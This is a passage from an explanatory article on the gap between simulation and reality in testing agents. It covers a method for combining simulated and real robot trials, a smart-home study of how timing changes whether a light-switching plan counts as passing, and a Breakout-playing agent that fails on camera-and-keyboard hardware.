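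The correction also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 7.9 points for the 40 real trials alone and 7.0 points for the combined estimate. Without the simulator, the team would need about 50 real trials to reach 7.0 points, so the simulator saves about a fifth of the work on hardware. Badithela and colleagues report a similar saving of 20 to 25 per cent in their experiments.

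How much the method saves depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the paired trials, which is 0.60 in this example. Suppose that single outcomes vary equally in both settings, with variance σ², and that the team runs n pairs and so many extra simulations that their own chance error is negligible. The two variances are then:

real trials alone: σ²/n

combined estimate: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

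The combined estimate is better only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, so ρ has to exceed 0.5. Compared with ignoring the simulator, the team needs only a fifth as many real trials if ρ is 0.9, but 40 per cent more if ρ is 0.3, because subtracting a poorly matched simulated result adds more noise than it removes.

A more cautious version multiplies every simulated result by a weight between 0 and 1. With the best weight, which equals ρ under the same assumptions, the variance is σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, so even a weak simulator can't make the estimate worse. But the team has to estimate the weight from a few pairs, which brings back some of that risk. Badithela and colleagues instead offer a hedged version that combines the method's range for the true success rate with a range from the real trials alone.

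This ρ differs from the correlations reported for SIMPLER and PolaRiS. Those compare the average scores of several programs, while ρ measures whether one program succeeds and fails in the same individual trials in simulation and on hardware. A simulator might rank five programs perfectly and still predict no better than chance which cup positions will make one of them fail. SureSim would then save no hardware trials, even with a correlation between average scores close to 1.

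The method also assumes that the team chooses the real trials at random from the situations it cares about. If the paired trials all take place on a tidy laboratory table, the corrected estimate may still be wrong for a cluttered kitchen.

### When is a light off?

An agent that controls a smart home acts through lamps, plugs and sensors, so its simulator can ignore grasping and friction, but timing still causes problems. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 240 trials in which a plan switched lights on or off, first in a simulator called SimuHome and then in a real home. All 240 passed in the simulator. The table shows how many failed in the home under four definitions of success.

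| What had to be true | Failures in 240 real trials |
|---|---|
| The system had registered the change when the command returned | 240 |
| The system reported the right state at the time of the check | 20 |
| A camera saw the light in the right state at the time of the check | 42 |
| The light was in the right state once everything had settled | 0 |

The 42 failures the camera caught were brief. Some checks came as little as 0.05 seconds after the command, when a lamp that was switching off could still be glowing. Most people would say a lamp that takes a quarter of a second to go out is working perfectly. The 17.5 per cent failure rate depends on the delays the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often smart lights fail.

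The delay matters when an agent acts on what it has just read. A home agent might switch off a heater through a smart plug, check its status at once and wrongly report that the house is safe. Zhan and colleagues used lights so that they could study the same kind of error without risk. Reports can also stay out of date for much longer. When someone turned on a television without using the system, the system kept reporting the old state. In the two cases with clear timing, this lasted at least about 160 seconds.

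SimVerity tests each definition of success separately, and gives one of three answers:

- It **clears** the simulator's pass if reliable evidence from the real home supports it, as it did for lights that had time to settle.
- It **abstains** if the evidence is missing or unreliable. A camera has to show before each session that it can tell a lit lamp from an unlit one, and the researchers discarded sessions in which sunlight or dusk made this impossible.
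- It **escalates** the case if trials that passed in simulation failed in the home, as they did when the check came too soon after switching off.

At an office and a second home, Zhan and colleagues found no failures in what the systems reported or in the settled state. The cameras there were too slow to capture events lasting fractions of a second, so SimVerity gave no verdict on brief failures. Counting that missing evidence as agreement would have made the two sites look better than the evidence allows.

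Adding a second simulator helped little. The researchers compared both simulators' results with 160 of the stored real trials, and the simulators agreed whenever both produced a result. The second simulator had a slower clock, so it could not test the shortest delay. Requiring trials to pass in both simulators lowered the failure rate among approved trials by 1.25 percentage points, but left a quarter of the trials without a result. Two simulators that model a light as either on or off will both fail to detect a half-dimmed lamp.

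Zhan and colleagues also used the earlier trials to predict failures in a setup they had not yet measured, a lamp controlled by a door sensor. They estimated the risk of failure for each definition of success and direction of switching. In all 11 test sessions, these forecasts beat a simpler one that ignored the definition of success. But in seven of the last eight sessions, when curtains kept the lighting steady, a table of each device's past delays did better still, so timing a particular lamp may be the best way to predict its failures.

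### An agent that plays by camera and keyboard

In SimVerity, plans that passed in simulation usually worked in the home after a short wait. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, describe a case in which almost nothing carried over from simulation to hardware. To create a cheap, safe platform for studying agents that control connected devices, they had an agent play the video game Breakout on a separate computer. The agent watches the screen through a camera and presses keys through a small circuit board that acts as a keyboard. Apart from the computers, the parts cost less than $400.

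In the ordinary simulation, the agent receives perfect images and the game waits for its decision. On the hardware, the images are slightly blurred and distorted, each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, and the game never waits. The researchers trained one agent in each setting for 10 million steps, and a third agent with camera images but no separate keyboard or time pressure. They scored them on a scale where random play is 0 and an average human player is 1:

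score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

| Where the agent trained | Training time | Score in simulation | Score with camera only | Score on full hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Camera only | 8.2 days | not tested | 0.65 | not tested |
| Full hardware | 19.1 days | not tested | not tested | 0.49 |

The agent trained in simulation did far better than a person in the simulator, but hardly better than random play on the hardware. The camera alone was enough to ruin its performance, although a person would barely notice the difference between the camera's images and the simulator's. As in the PolaRiS experiment with mixed settings, the images caused problems even when the simulator reproduced the movements correctly.

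This is close to a worst case, because the simulation didn't prepare the agent for a camera. Developers often vary the colours, lighting and physics during training so that a program can't rely on one exact picture, and Li and colleagues list walking robots and robot hands among the successes of this approach. Varied training might have removed much of the gap in Breakout too. Zhou and colleagues tested only one game and an old, simple learning method, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other agents.

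Training on the hardware took more than 60 times as long, and the resulting agent still reached only half the human score. When the researchers moved the cropped part of the camera picture up by five pixels, the agent's score fell from 0.49 to 0.02. A result on real hardware can therefore fail to carry over to the same hardware if the camera shifts slightly.
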